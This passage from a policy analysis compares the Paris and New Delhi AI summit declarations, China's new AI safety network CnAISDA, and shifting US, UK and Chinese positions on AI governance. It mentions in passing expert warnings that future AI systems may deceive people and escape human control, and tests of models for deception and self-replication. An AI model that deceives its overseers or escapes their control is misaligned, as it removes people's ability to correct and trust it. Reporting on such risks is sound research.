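China very probably stayed out of the declaration as well. Neither source mentions it, and France would have had good reason to announce that one of the world's largest military powers had joined. The declaration was fairly close to Beijing's stated position. In UN talks, China has supported banning a narrow class of fully autonomous weapons that nobody can stop once they are running. It may have preferred to keep the subject in those talks, or to avoid a commitment that its main military rival had refused.

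The Paris statement's limit to civil uses therefore mattered to China's decision to sign. France could invite China to endorse principles for AI in hospitals and schools without bringing up what the Chinese military was building. Beijing and Washington did not visibly split over weapons, since neither seems to have wanted the French text on the subject.

### What Beijing made of the American absence

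On 13 February, the global edition of the state-run China Daily contrasted China's signature with the American refusal on its front page. Cao (2025) wrote in *China pursues AI development benefiting all* that Xi's initiative had "greater relevance" now that the United States had not joined the collective pledge. The newspaper's Hong Kong site carried the article the next day as *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025).

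Cao attributed the point about relevance to "analysts", but the article does not quote either of its two analysts making it. Yasir Habib Khan, who heads a research institute in Pakistan, said China was offering opportunities to developing countries. Andy Mok of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, praised DeepSeek as an example of China providing global public goods. Cao made the United States look more isolated than it was by not mentioning that Britain had also refused to sign. Cao also reported that American technology would "not be open to all". Vance had said he wanted to keep it from adversaries, but he had also invited the other governments to become America's partners.

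The state broadcaster's website was fairer. CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* gave the British government's explanation in full, along with some of Vance's objections to regulation. It also quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic on the need for more urgency, but left out his demand that democracies stay ahead in AI. By 1 March, GONG was drawing the same contrast between signers and refusers in Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper that belongs to China's science ministry.

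These articles show that Beijing saw a chance to look like the responsible power, especially to developing countries, but they are weaker evidence that it signed for that reason. China had agreed to attend before Trump was elected, and the text was nearly final before it became clear that the United States would refuse to sign. It isn't known when Beijing decided to sign. If the United States had signed too, China would have lost some good publicity, but the statement would have contained the same support for the UN and for capacity-building.

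The delegation's behaviour also doesn't suggest a campaign. Geopolitechs described the delegation as "quite low-key" despite Zhang's rank. Xinhua's summary of his speech contains no criticism of the United States, whatever he may have said at the Élysée dinner. Guo explained the signature without mentioning Washington, and answered Vance only when a foreign reporter asked him to. The delegation may have kept quiet deliberately, since Vance was already annoying the Europeans. But some of the Chinese attendees whom Geopolitechs met had not come to Paris expecting to exploit a split, because they had assumed that the United States and the EU agreed on AI safety. Vance's attack on European regulation shocked them.

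China also wanted good relations with France, a reason to sign that had little to do with AI. On the day of his speech, Zhang met Macron and talked about the next 60 years of relations between the two countries. In Xinhua's account, Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and reaffirmed France's commitment to "strategic autonomy", which here means a Europe that does not simply follow Washington. China had an interest in encouraging that, and refusing to sign the host's statement the next day would not have helped. Two Chinese companies, Baidu and Lenovo, were also founding members of the French-backed coalition for sustainable AI.

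Geopolitechs reported that most of the Chinese attendees doubted that China and the EU would work closely together on AI, given their differences in ideology and policy. Some of the experts were more worried that continued exclusion would push China into building a separate system of AI standards, as had happened with the governance of the internet and data. Anyone who shared that worry had reason to want China to sign a statement that gave the UN more of the work, whether or not the United States signed.

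## The Chinese AI safety experts at the side events

Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing talked to the summit about development and cooperation, while other Chinese visitors, mostly professors and heads of research institutes, talked at side events about people losing control of AI. The best known was Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to London, who now runs CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to the introduction to Fu (2025), *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*, on the website China-US Focus, she led the Chinese scholars at the summit.

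Several members of the group advised the Chinese government or worked for institutions under a ministry, but unlike Zhang, they did not speak for the government. Their remarks are good evidence of what Beijing was willing to let prominent people say abroad, but weaker evidence of its policy.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio

On 10 February Fu and Yoshua Bengio, who had led the International AI Safety Report, joined a panel on the science of AI safety at a forum run by the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* describes their exchanges as heated. Fu thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" document and said she had not finished the Chinese translation, which was around 400 pages. She also teased him about the name "AI Safety Institute". She said China had called its own body a network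 because there were already lots of institutes and "network" emphasised collaboration.

Fu and Bengio disagreed mainly about open-source AI. Fu argued that it gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that the secrecy of the large companies "makes people nervous". Bengio replied that open source also gives criminals easy access to the technology. But he conceded that it was easier to spot safety problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

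Tests of DeepSeek's models later that year gave some support to both Fu and Bengio. CrowdStrike could look for political triggers in R1 because it had the weights, which is the kind of scrutiny Fu had in mind. But finding a flaw does not fix the copies already downloaded. The US government's testers found an updated R1 much more likely than American models to comply with malicious requests, which was Bengio's worry. Fu's argument is strongest for models that could not help anyone do much damage, and weakens as open models become more capable.

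Fu's own side, CISS, Tsinghua University, published a smoother account of the panel. It called the discussion "lively" but left out her jokes and her remark, which the BBC reported, that the Chinese move faster than the West "but it's full of problems". It did report her saying that China paid close attention to international discussions of "AGI risks", meaning the risks of artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most intellectual work. Two days later, Fu made the same point in the South China Morning Post, but *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025) referred to "the risks of generative AI". That wording is much milder, though an editor may simply have misread the abbreviation.

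Fu was pessimistic about working with the United States. Zhao, in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, quoted her as warning that if the two countries could not get along, "the probability of the machine winning will be high". Fu said she had first used this line in 2019, in reply to Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. She blamed Washington for the bad relations and described geopolitical interference as a third level of concern about AI safety, after the harm from present applications and the risks of future systems. Her warning was partly a complaint about American efforts to hold back Chinese technology, but it was far more direct about losing control of AI than anything in the published summary of Zhang's speech.

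### How China got a counterpart to the safety institutes

The network that Fu mentioned on the panel was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is the main study of it. The paper traces the idea to the Bletchley summit, after which some well-connected Chinese experts began to want an institute like the British and American ones.

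In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a conference in Beijing responded warmly when the physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject of AI safety. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without saying which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national AI safety institute, and some put up websites before any government announcement.

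In November 2024 the US Commerce Department held the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. The network had ten founding members and did not include China, though some Chinese experts attended individual sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists the explanations that observers were discussing in private: Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or officials in Beijing may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. Nobody has settled which explanation is right, but not having an institute had clearly become a handicap for China.

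CnAISDA has eight founding members, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) sorts into three types. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, often with some of these institutions.)

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **State-backed laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
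- **Government-affiliated think tanks:** two bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) and CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development).

CCID differs from the other members because it mostly serves industry and had done little on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to argue for development against the members more concerned with safety. Two bodies that set themselves up in 2024 with "safety" in their names, one in Beijing and one in Shanghai, are not on the list.

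With a network, the government did not have to choose a winner among the rivals. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* interprets the network less kindly, as a sign that no Chinese institution was in charge of AI safety and that the government had not decided what it wanted. Both explanations could be true, since an undecided government has good reason not to pick a winner.

The English name puts safety before development, while the Chinese name, which translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", puts development first. Singer and colleagues think this may be a deliberate appeal to two audiences. The English name wasn't very settled, though. Tsinghua's own report on the launch put development first, and Fu kept calling it a "network".

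### The launch on 11 February

CnAISDA introduced itself at an official side event on the summit's second day. Most details come from *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an account by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which helped to organise the event. The institute counted more than 150 registrations at the venue and over 140,000 viewers online.

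Xue Lan, who heads the institute and advises China's cabinet, chaired the meeting. He presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, representing the country in dealings with the other institutes. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, praised DeepSeek's low-cost models and said AI also brought many risks. He had been much blunter in Shanghai the previous July. Singer and colleagues quote him as saying there, about a future AI "species", that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

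Much of the rest was about Chinese progress. Hu Guodong, who runs a laboratory at the industry ministry, described AI on farms and in hospitals, and Wei Liang of CAICT went through China's technical standards. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua, said that security should create good conditions for innovation and not become an excuse for sacrificing development.

In the organisers' account, the clearest warnings about extreme risk came from two foreign guests. Tegmark wanted powerful AI systems to pass safety standards before release, as medicines and nuclear plants must. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, argued that managing the risk of losing control of frontier AI depends mostly on coordination among the few countries that can build it, and that the UN has a limited role in this.

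CnAISDA also handed out a document at the event, the "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. It has six proposals:

1. a global framework with the UN as the central platform and the safety institutes in an active role, able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models";
2. cooperation against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals;
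3. scientific agreement on risks and red lines, with early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans";
4. more sharing of information on safety standards, regulation and research;
5. international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks;
6. help for developing countries to govern AI, including shared platforms for safety testing.

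The first and last points are familiar from Chinese diplomacy. The third is not in the Paris statement. On the day China signed that text, a group of its leading institutions was asking for the kind of thresholds that the Seoul ministers had wanted and France had left out. The Chinese government evidently did not mind its experts raising the subject, even though its diplomats had not raised it themselves.

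The Chinese version of that point is a little weaker. It calls for "early warning" about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds, which would require deciding in advance how much danger is unacceptable. The first proposal is also hard to reconcile with what Fu had told Bengio the day before. Nobody can curb the spread of a dangerous model once its developer has published the weights, so the proposal implies that some models should stay closed. Neither Fu nor the document specifies which ones.

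### Compared with the British and American institutes

Before the launch, DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office, and no named director. Four months later, Singer and colleagues had more information but still found neither.

| | CnAISDA | UK and US institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Network of existing institutions with an unclear link to the government | New government bodies |
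| Staff | Apparently none of its own | More than 100 full-time in the UK institute |
| Funding | Apparently no separate budget | £50 million a year for the UK institute |
| Testing | None of its own, though some members test models | Both test advanced models |
| Main work | Representing China abroad and advising the government | Testing and research, along with contacts abroad |

Spreading the job among existing organisations is not in itself a sign of bad faith, since Canada, France and India did the same. The Chinese network differed from the British and American institutes less in formal powers than in resources. In early 2025 those institutes could not compel companies to hand over their models either, and depended on voluntary agreements, but they had staff, money and access to unreleased systems.

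Chinese regulators require companies to assess generative AI services for security, but Singer and colleagues write that these assessments are mainly about politically sensitive content. At least three CnAISDA members, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy, had tested models for dangers such as advice on making chemical weapons, though the quality of that work was sometimes hard to judge. The regulators had legal powers over AI companies and these members had some ability to test for severe risks, but CnAISDA did not bring the two together.

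### Whether it mattered in Beijing

Singer and colleagues call the launch a "significant victory" for people who had warned about catastrophic risk for years. They note that Xue and Yao had written with Bengio in the journal Science about an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI, and that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had warned the UN Security Council about human extinction. CnAISDA gave such people a platform with the state's apparent approval. It also gave foreign institutes a Chinese body to contact outside the UN system that Beijing usually prefers.

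Geopolitechs described CnAISDA as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, and doubted that listing nearly all of China's top AI institutions under one name meant much without authority, money or an agenda. It thought CnAISDA existed to talk to foreigners and was unlikely to test models any time soon.

Singer and colleagues also think that the party backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a place in international discussions, and they found few signs that CnAISDA had any domestic role. The two sides disagree about whether sincere experts can use a mainly diplomatic job to gain influence at home.

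As early evidence that they can, Singer and colleagues cite a Politburo study session in April 2025. Its official summary referred to "unprecedented risks" from AI and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The link is weak because Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo, is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a CnAISDA member. The party had also called for a supervision system nine months earlier. The leadership may have heard the same concerns from several sources.

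### The record since Paris

CnAISDA's first big public appearance after the launch was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where it organised a three-hour session on development and safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that none of the conference's main sessions had focused on safety before. Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, told the audience that the institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which until then only CnAISDA's own people had said. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

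CAICT used the session to publish a new version of the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024. The new version added a promise to take part in international dialogue and a mention of "frontier fields", but it dropped AI agents and AI in robots and did not define the frontier risks. Concordia AI counted five new companies. DeepSeek was in the first round but not the second, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by Singer and colleagues.

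The same article described CnAISDA as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", still without its own staff or budget. Its members were more active than the network itself. During the conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks and tested 18 models against it for dangers such as help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. They used testing software from the British institute.

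Fu and Bengio had found some common ground by then. Just before the conference, both signed the "Shanghai Consensus", in which Chinese and Western experts warned that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. Xue and Yao signed it too. Contact between institutions was harder, at least with Americans, because in March 2025 the US government had put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers.

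The latest CnAISDA event on record is a private evening meeting on 18 July 2026, during that year's World AI Conference. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), more than 70 people came, including members of British and American delegations to the conference and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", which the account does not explain. Others presented safety benchmarks and a model for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is. Participants discussed recognising each other's standards, but the organisers announced no agreement or joint test and named no foreign safety institute among the guests.

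Outside observers still disagree. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI, cites CnAISDA as a reason for hope, along with President Xi's call the day before that meeting to "forestall loss of control". Xi's call is important, but he had already demanded human control of AI in 2023, before CnAISDA existed, so it is weak evidence of CnAISDA's influence.

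*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives the differing impressions of two analysts who attended the conference. Paul Triolo thought foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute, because a set of specialised bodies was developing instead, with Shanghai building the testing tools and Beijing working out which risks to test for. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still meant security and control of information. He found that Chinese AI companies mostly treated safety as a matter of compliance and gave loss of control little priority, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

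Triolo's account is the more encouraging, but he also identified the main weakness. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most capable tester in the network, builds frontier models itself, and he saw little public evidence that it had the legal power to examine DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models before release.

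## New Delhi, one year later, where all three governments signed

The next meeting in the series, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026. On 20 February Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation, told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day India released the summit's closing text, the New Delhi Declaration, which the United States, China and the United Kingdom had all endorsed.

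Kratsios's speech is consistent with the American endorsement, because the declaration does not ask for any global governance. The American decision to sign therefore helps to test the explanations for the refusal in Paris, though imperfectly, because the text, the host and the American agenda had all changed since.

### A declaration without the United Nations

The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers seven subjects, which the hosts called "chakras": access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. Under most headings, the participants "recognize" or "take note of" something connected with the summit, such as a playbook on training workers or the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI from other countries. The text's title, unlike that of the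 Paris statement, has no adjectives such as "inclusive" or "sustainable".

| Subject | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN bodies | Commitment to start a Global Dialogue and a scientific panel | No mention of the UN |
| International governance | A priority, through "coordination in international governance" | "International cooperation" only; the word "governance" does not appear |
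| Inclusion and gender | "Inclusive" in the title and throughout; gender equality mentioned | Neither word appears; AI should "uplift all sections of society" |
| Human rights | AI should be "human rights based" | Not mentioned |
| Environment | AI "sustainable for people and the planet"; an observatory on energy use | Energy-efficient AI; demands on natural resources acknowledged |
| Sovereignty | Countries should own their "transition strategies" | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" |
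| Voluntary language | "Voluntary" once, about commitments from earlier summits | "Voluntary" ten times |
| Safety | "Safe, secure and trustworthy"; the safety summits praised | "Secure, trustworthy and robust"; neither "safety" nor "risk" appears |

Some press reports made the declaration sound closer to the Paris text than it is. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, described its principles as inclusive and human-centric, and listed ethical safeguards and transparency among its aims. None of those terms is in the official version. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn described a cautious tone on dangers ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration names no dangers. The participants say only that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important", and recommend "industry-led voluntary measures", technical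 solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

The wording was ready before the delegations arrived, as it had been in Paris. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft of 10 February that EU governments received, differs from the final text only in small corrections to the English. The draft therefore already left out the UN ten days before Kratsios spoke. It is unclear whether the Americans had asked India to leave it out or whether India had learned from Paris what they would refuse.

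India held the declaration back for a day to collect more endorsements, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The total was 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Of the six Bletchley countries that were not on the Paris list, only Turkey is also missing from the New Delhi list. Seven states that signed in Paris, including South Africa and Nigeria, are not on the New Delhi list.

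Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, told Dawn that the breadth of support was a bad sign. She said the endorsement by the United States, "which held out in Paris", showed that the industry approved of the agenda. Her description fits the text, which places no requirements on companies, but it does not establish that companies shaped the text.

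Safety did come up in New Delhi outside the declaration. Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Leading AI companies made two voluntary commitments, to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in underrepresented languages. Neither commitment deals with severe risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and threats to national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome left out both subjects.

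### Whom the three governments sent

China sent a much less senior delegation to New Delhi than to Paris. Its leader was Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, the same rank China had sent to Bletchley, whereas a vice premier had gone to Paris. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), a report for TIME, described China as "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

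China took part in the ordinary work of the New Delhi summit, but nobody from its top leadership came. Chen spoke at the plenary session on 19 February and held talks with other delegations, according to I-AIIG (2026), the Tsinghua University institute that had helped to run the Chinese side event in Paris. Officials from the foreign ministry and the embassy also attended. Liang Zheng, a researcher at the institute, had sat on a working group before the summit and made recommendations on the summit's final documents.

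The holiday and India's long rivalry with China are both likely reasons. But India's consul general in Shanghai, quoted by NDTV, called Chinese participation a sign of "growing positive momentum" between the two countries, as a diplomat in his position would be expected to do.

Chen's speech was close to Zhang Guoqing's in Paris, with slightly more about danger. He presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, promised to help carry out the UN resolution on capacity-building that China had led, and said that countries had to deal with AI's risks together. China then endorsed a declaration that mentions neither the UN nor risk. It got some of what it wanted, including language on affordable access and a cautious sentence in favour of open-source applications "where appropriate". But its readiness to sign without the UN commitments suggests that those commitments had made the Paris text attractive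 to Beijing but were not a condition of its signature.

The American delegation was also more junior. Kratsios came in place of the vice president, with under secretaries from the State and Commerce departments and Ambassador Sergio Gor, as the White House announced. Britain sent a more senior delegation, with its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to the UK government (2026).

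### What the American signature says about Paris

The New Delhi text is the strongest evidence against the idea that the United States refused to sign in Paris because China was signing. A year after Paris, the same administration endorsed a joint text alongside China. Russia, Iran and Cuba endorsed it too, and American aircraft had bombed Iran's nuclear sites only eight months earlier. An administration that objected on principle to joint texts with authoritarian governments would not have endorsed this one. Relations between Washington and Beijing may have been worse in February 2025, though, so China's presence could still have mattered a little then.

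The United States signed the declaration but was still competing with China. Kratsios repeated much of Vance's warning about suppliers in politer language. In Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he promised technology with little "backdoor risk" and without "embedded political orthodoxies", and called America the only AI superpower "willing and able to truly empower partner nations". He also implied that rival countries' breakthroughs had borrowed from American models.

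The explanation that the Trump administration disliked multilateral governance is now stronger, and the best evidence for it is a vote in New York. On 12 February, a week before the summit's plenary, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the scientific panel on AI, one of the two UN bodies that the Paris signatories had promised to start. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost it by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did China and Russia. Nine days after the vote, the United States endorsed an international text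 on AI that left out both UN bodies.

This explanation doesn't fit well with what happened in August 2025, when the General Assembly created both bodies by consensus. The United States could have forced a vote but did not, although it was willing to oppose a resolution alone. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that at the same meeting the United States called for a vote on an unrelated resolution, about the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. Perhaps the administration thought the bodies harmless until they began to take shape, or perhaps its policy hardened over the year. Either way, its opposition may have been less settled in February 2025 than Kratsios made it sound in New Delhi, where he said the administration had now stated it "many times".

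An objection to the vocabulary also remains a possible explanation for the American refusal to sign in Paris, and there is now better evidence for it. In 2025 no named American official had complained about such language in the Paris text. In New Delhi, Kratsios complained of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", which he said became excuses for "bureaucratic management and centralization". He wasn't discussing the Paris statement, but he probably would have disliked the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title.

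The Indian drafters avoided the disputed words but kept much of their meaning. The declaration has headings on "democratizing" AI resources and on "access for social empowerment", and opens with a Sanskrit motto that it translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The participants also acknowledge that AI makes growing demands on energy and natural resources. The United States accepted all of this. So if it did object to "inclusive" and "sustainable" in Paris, it probably objected more to the words' political associations than to the idea that poorer countries should have access to AI.

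Kratsios's objections to the vocabulary and to the governance were nearly the same, since he treated climate and equity as pretexts for centralising power. The declaration dropped both, and we can't tell from its text which omission mattered more. The vote in New York suggests that governance did, since the American representative objected there to what the UN was doing, whatever words it used.

The administration's decision to sign in New Delhi after refusing in Paris is least useful as evidence of how much it opposed regulation, because neither text would have regulated anyone. However, the New Delhi text leaves out the Paris references to "international frameworks", which may have made it slightly easier to accept. Kratsios was also less hostile to regulation than Vance had sounded. He said public trust in AI required "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks", and he wanted rules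 written for particular uses and sectors.

Brookings concluded that the Trump administration might be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation even while it rejected binding rules and new international bodies. The conclusion about what the administration rejected is convincing, but the claim about its openness needs qualifying, because the United States had refused to sign the Paris statement, which was also non-binding. To win American support, a text apparently also had to avoid requests for anything that could grow into an institution. Kratsios did not value even such texts very highly. The day before India released the declaration, he told governments that looking after their own people did not mean joining "purely symbolic" efforts, a phrase that fits the declaration his government was about to endorse fairly well.

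### India, trade and the export programme

The United States may have signed for reasons that had little to do with the wording. The most important is that it wanted something from India that week. On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips and the materials for making them, in which China was the obvious rival. The two governments also signed a bilateral statement on AI, which promised a global approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as Dawn reported. In the same statement they rejected the "paralysis of fear", according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. The bilateral statement was much closer to the administration's views than the summit declaration was.

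The summit followed a bad year for relations between the United States and India. In 2025 Washington put heavy tariffs on Indian goods, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil. Fortune (2026) reported that the United States would lower its reciprocal tariff from 25% to 18% and remove a further 25% levy after Modi agreed to stop the purchases. Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, saw the agreements at the summit as a renewal of the technology relationship after the "turbulence of 2025". Refusing to sign Modi's declaration on the weekend of that reconciliation would have been rude and pointless.

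France had been a less comfortable host than India because the United States was quarreling with the EU over its technology laws. But India had co-chaired the Paris summit, so the contrast between the hosts is smaller than it looks.

The American agenda had changed as well. The administration had gone to Paris without an AI plan, but by 2026 it had a programme for exporting American AI, and Kratsios spent much of his speech promoting it. Vance had offered poorer countries partnership without saying who would pay for it. Kratsios said developing countries were short of money and technical skill, and announced help with both. American development and export-credit agencies would finance purchases, and a new branch of the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, would help governments use the technology. A "National Champions Initiative" would include partner countries' own companies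 in the American package. The declaration supported the "wide-scale diffusion" of AI, which suited the American plan to export it.

These causes probably worked together. Good relations with India explain why the United States would want to sign, and the export programme explains why it could like the subject. But neither would easily have led it to sign a commitment to the two UN bodies, given how it voted on 12 February.

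### Britain's reasons a year later

Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its official reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, which were that the statement was unclear on global governance and covered national security too little. The New Delhi Declaration does not address global governance or mention national security, so it is weaker than the Paris statement by both of Britain's standards.

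Baroness Twycross had also written in her July 2025 letter that British AI legislation must fit "within a broader global approach to AI security". The declaration contains nothing that would help to build such an approach. The British announcement before the summit was mostly about growth, jobs and public services, which suggests that ministers were no longer looking to these meetings for agreements on security.

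Some evidence still suggests that Britain's concern about clarity was sincere. After the vote on the UN panel, the British representative urged its members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Britain had found this kind of practical detail lacking in Paris. It may have decided to leave such questions to the UN and sign the New Delhi text as a courtesy to India, with which it had signed a trade agreement in July 2025.

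The simplest pattern is that Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits, declining to sign in Paris and signing in New Delhi. Two summits are too few to prove that Britain was following the United States, and it did not do so at the UN, where only Paraguay voted with the Americans. New Delhi does show that thin wording on governance and security was not enough by itself to stop Britain from signing.

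### The two governments between the summits

The American position had become more explicit over the previous year. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and recommended using America's position in those bodies to argue for its own approach. It also told the government's testing centre to examine frontier models for national security risks, so the administration had not dismissed every severe risk. In September Kratsios went further at the UN Security Council, rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reported that he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", and noted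 that he seemed to want a smaller role for such bodies rather than American leadership within them. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay outside any global agreement on handling an AI disaster. That autumn the United States told the UN's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive".

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan, and used it to support the two UN bodies. The same day, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with U.N. Under-Secretary-General*, 2025). At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, Ma said countries urgently needed a consensus on global governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign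 Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). The next day he praised the creation of the panel and the dialogue as a significant step forward (Ma, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). China had its own interests in UN governance. CSIS thought the Communist Party saw it as a way to blunt American leadership and gain soft power. Shen, in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, cited UN resolutions against "excessive" export controls and mentioned preparations for the AI cooperation organisation that China had proposed in July. An organisation founded by China would be hard to reconcile with the UN's role as the main channel. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, China's representative asked it to make capacity-building a "core issue", and the UN's summary records no mention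 of severe risks by the representative.

### Direct talks in 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. The incident channel was more specific than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts. The administration that announced it had spent a year telling the UN to keep out of AI.

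The bilateral dialogue further weakens the idea that Washington would not make agreements on AI with Beijing. It also fits the view that the United States objected to global bodies, where it can lose a vote by 117 to 2. China evidently did not insist that the UN host every conversation. Countries that went to Paris and New Delhi to get a say in how the world governs AI are not part of the dialogue.

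Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said that they saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December. His officials had rarely used that word about AI abroad. In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and Beijing had used almost the same wording since Xi's initiative of 2023.

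The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the most definite claim. According to Voice of America, he said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement. Biden and Xi had affirmed that principle only for nuclear weapons, and the agreement Bessent described would extend it to every military use of AI. It would also have been a large change in position for both governments, neither of which had joined the French declaration on AI-enabled weapons.
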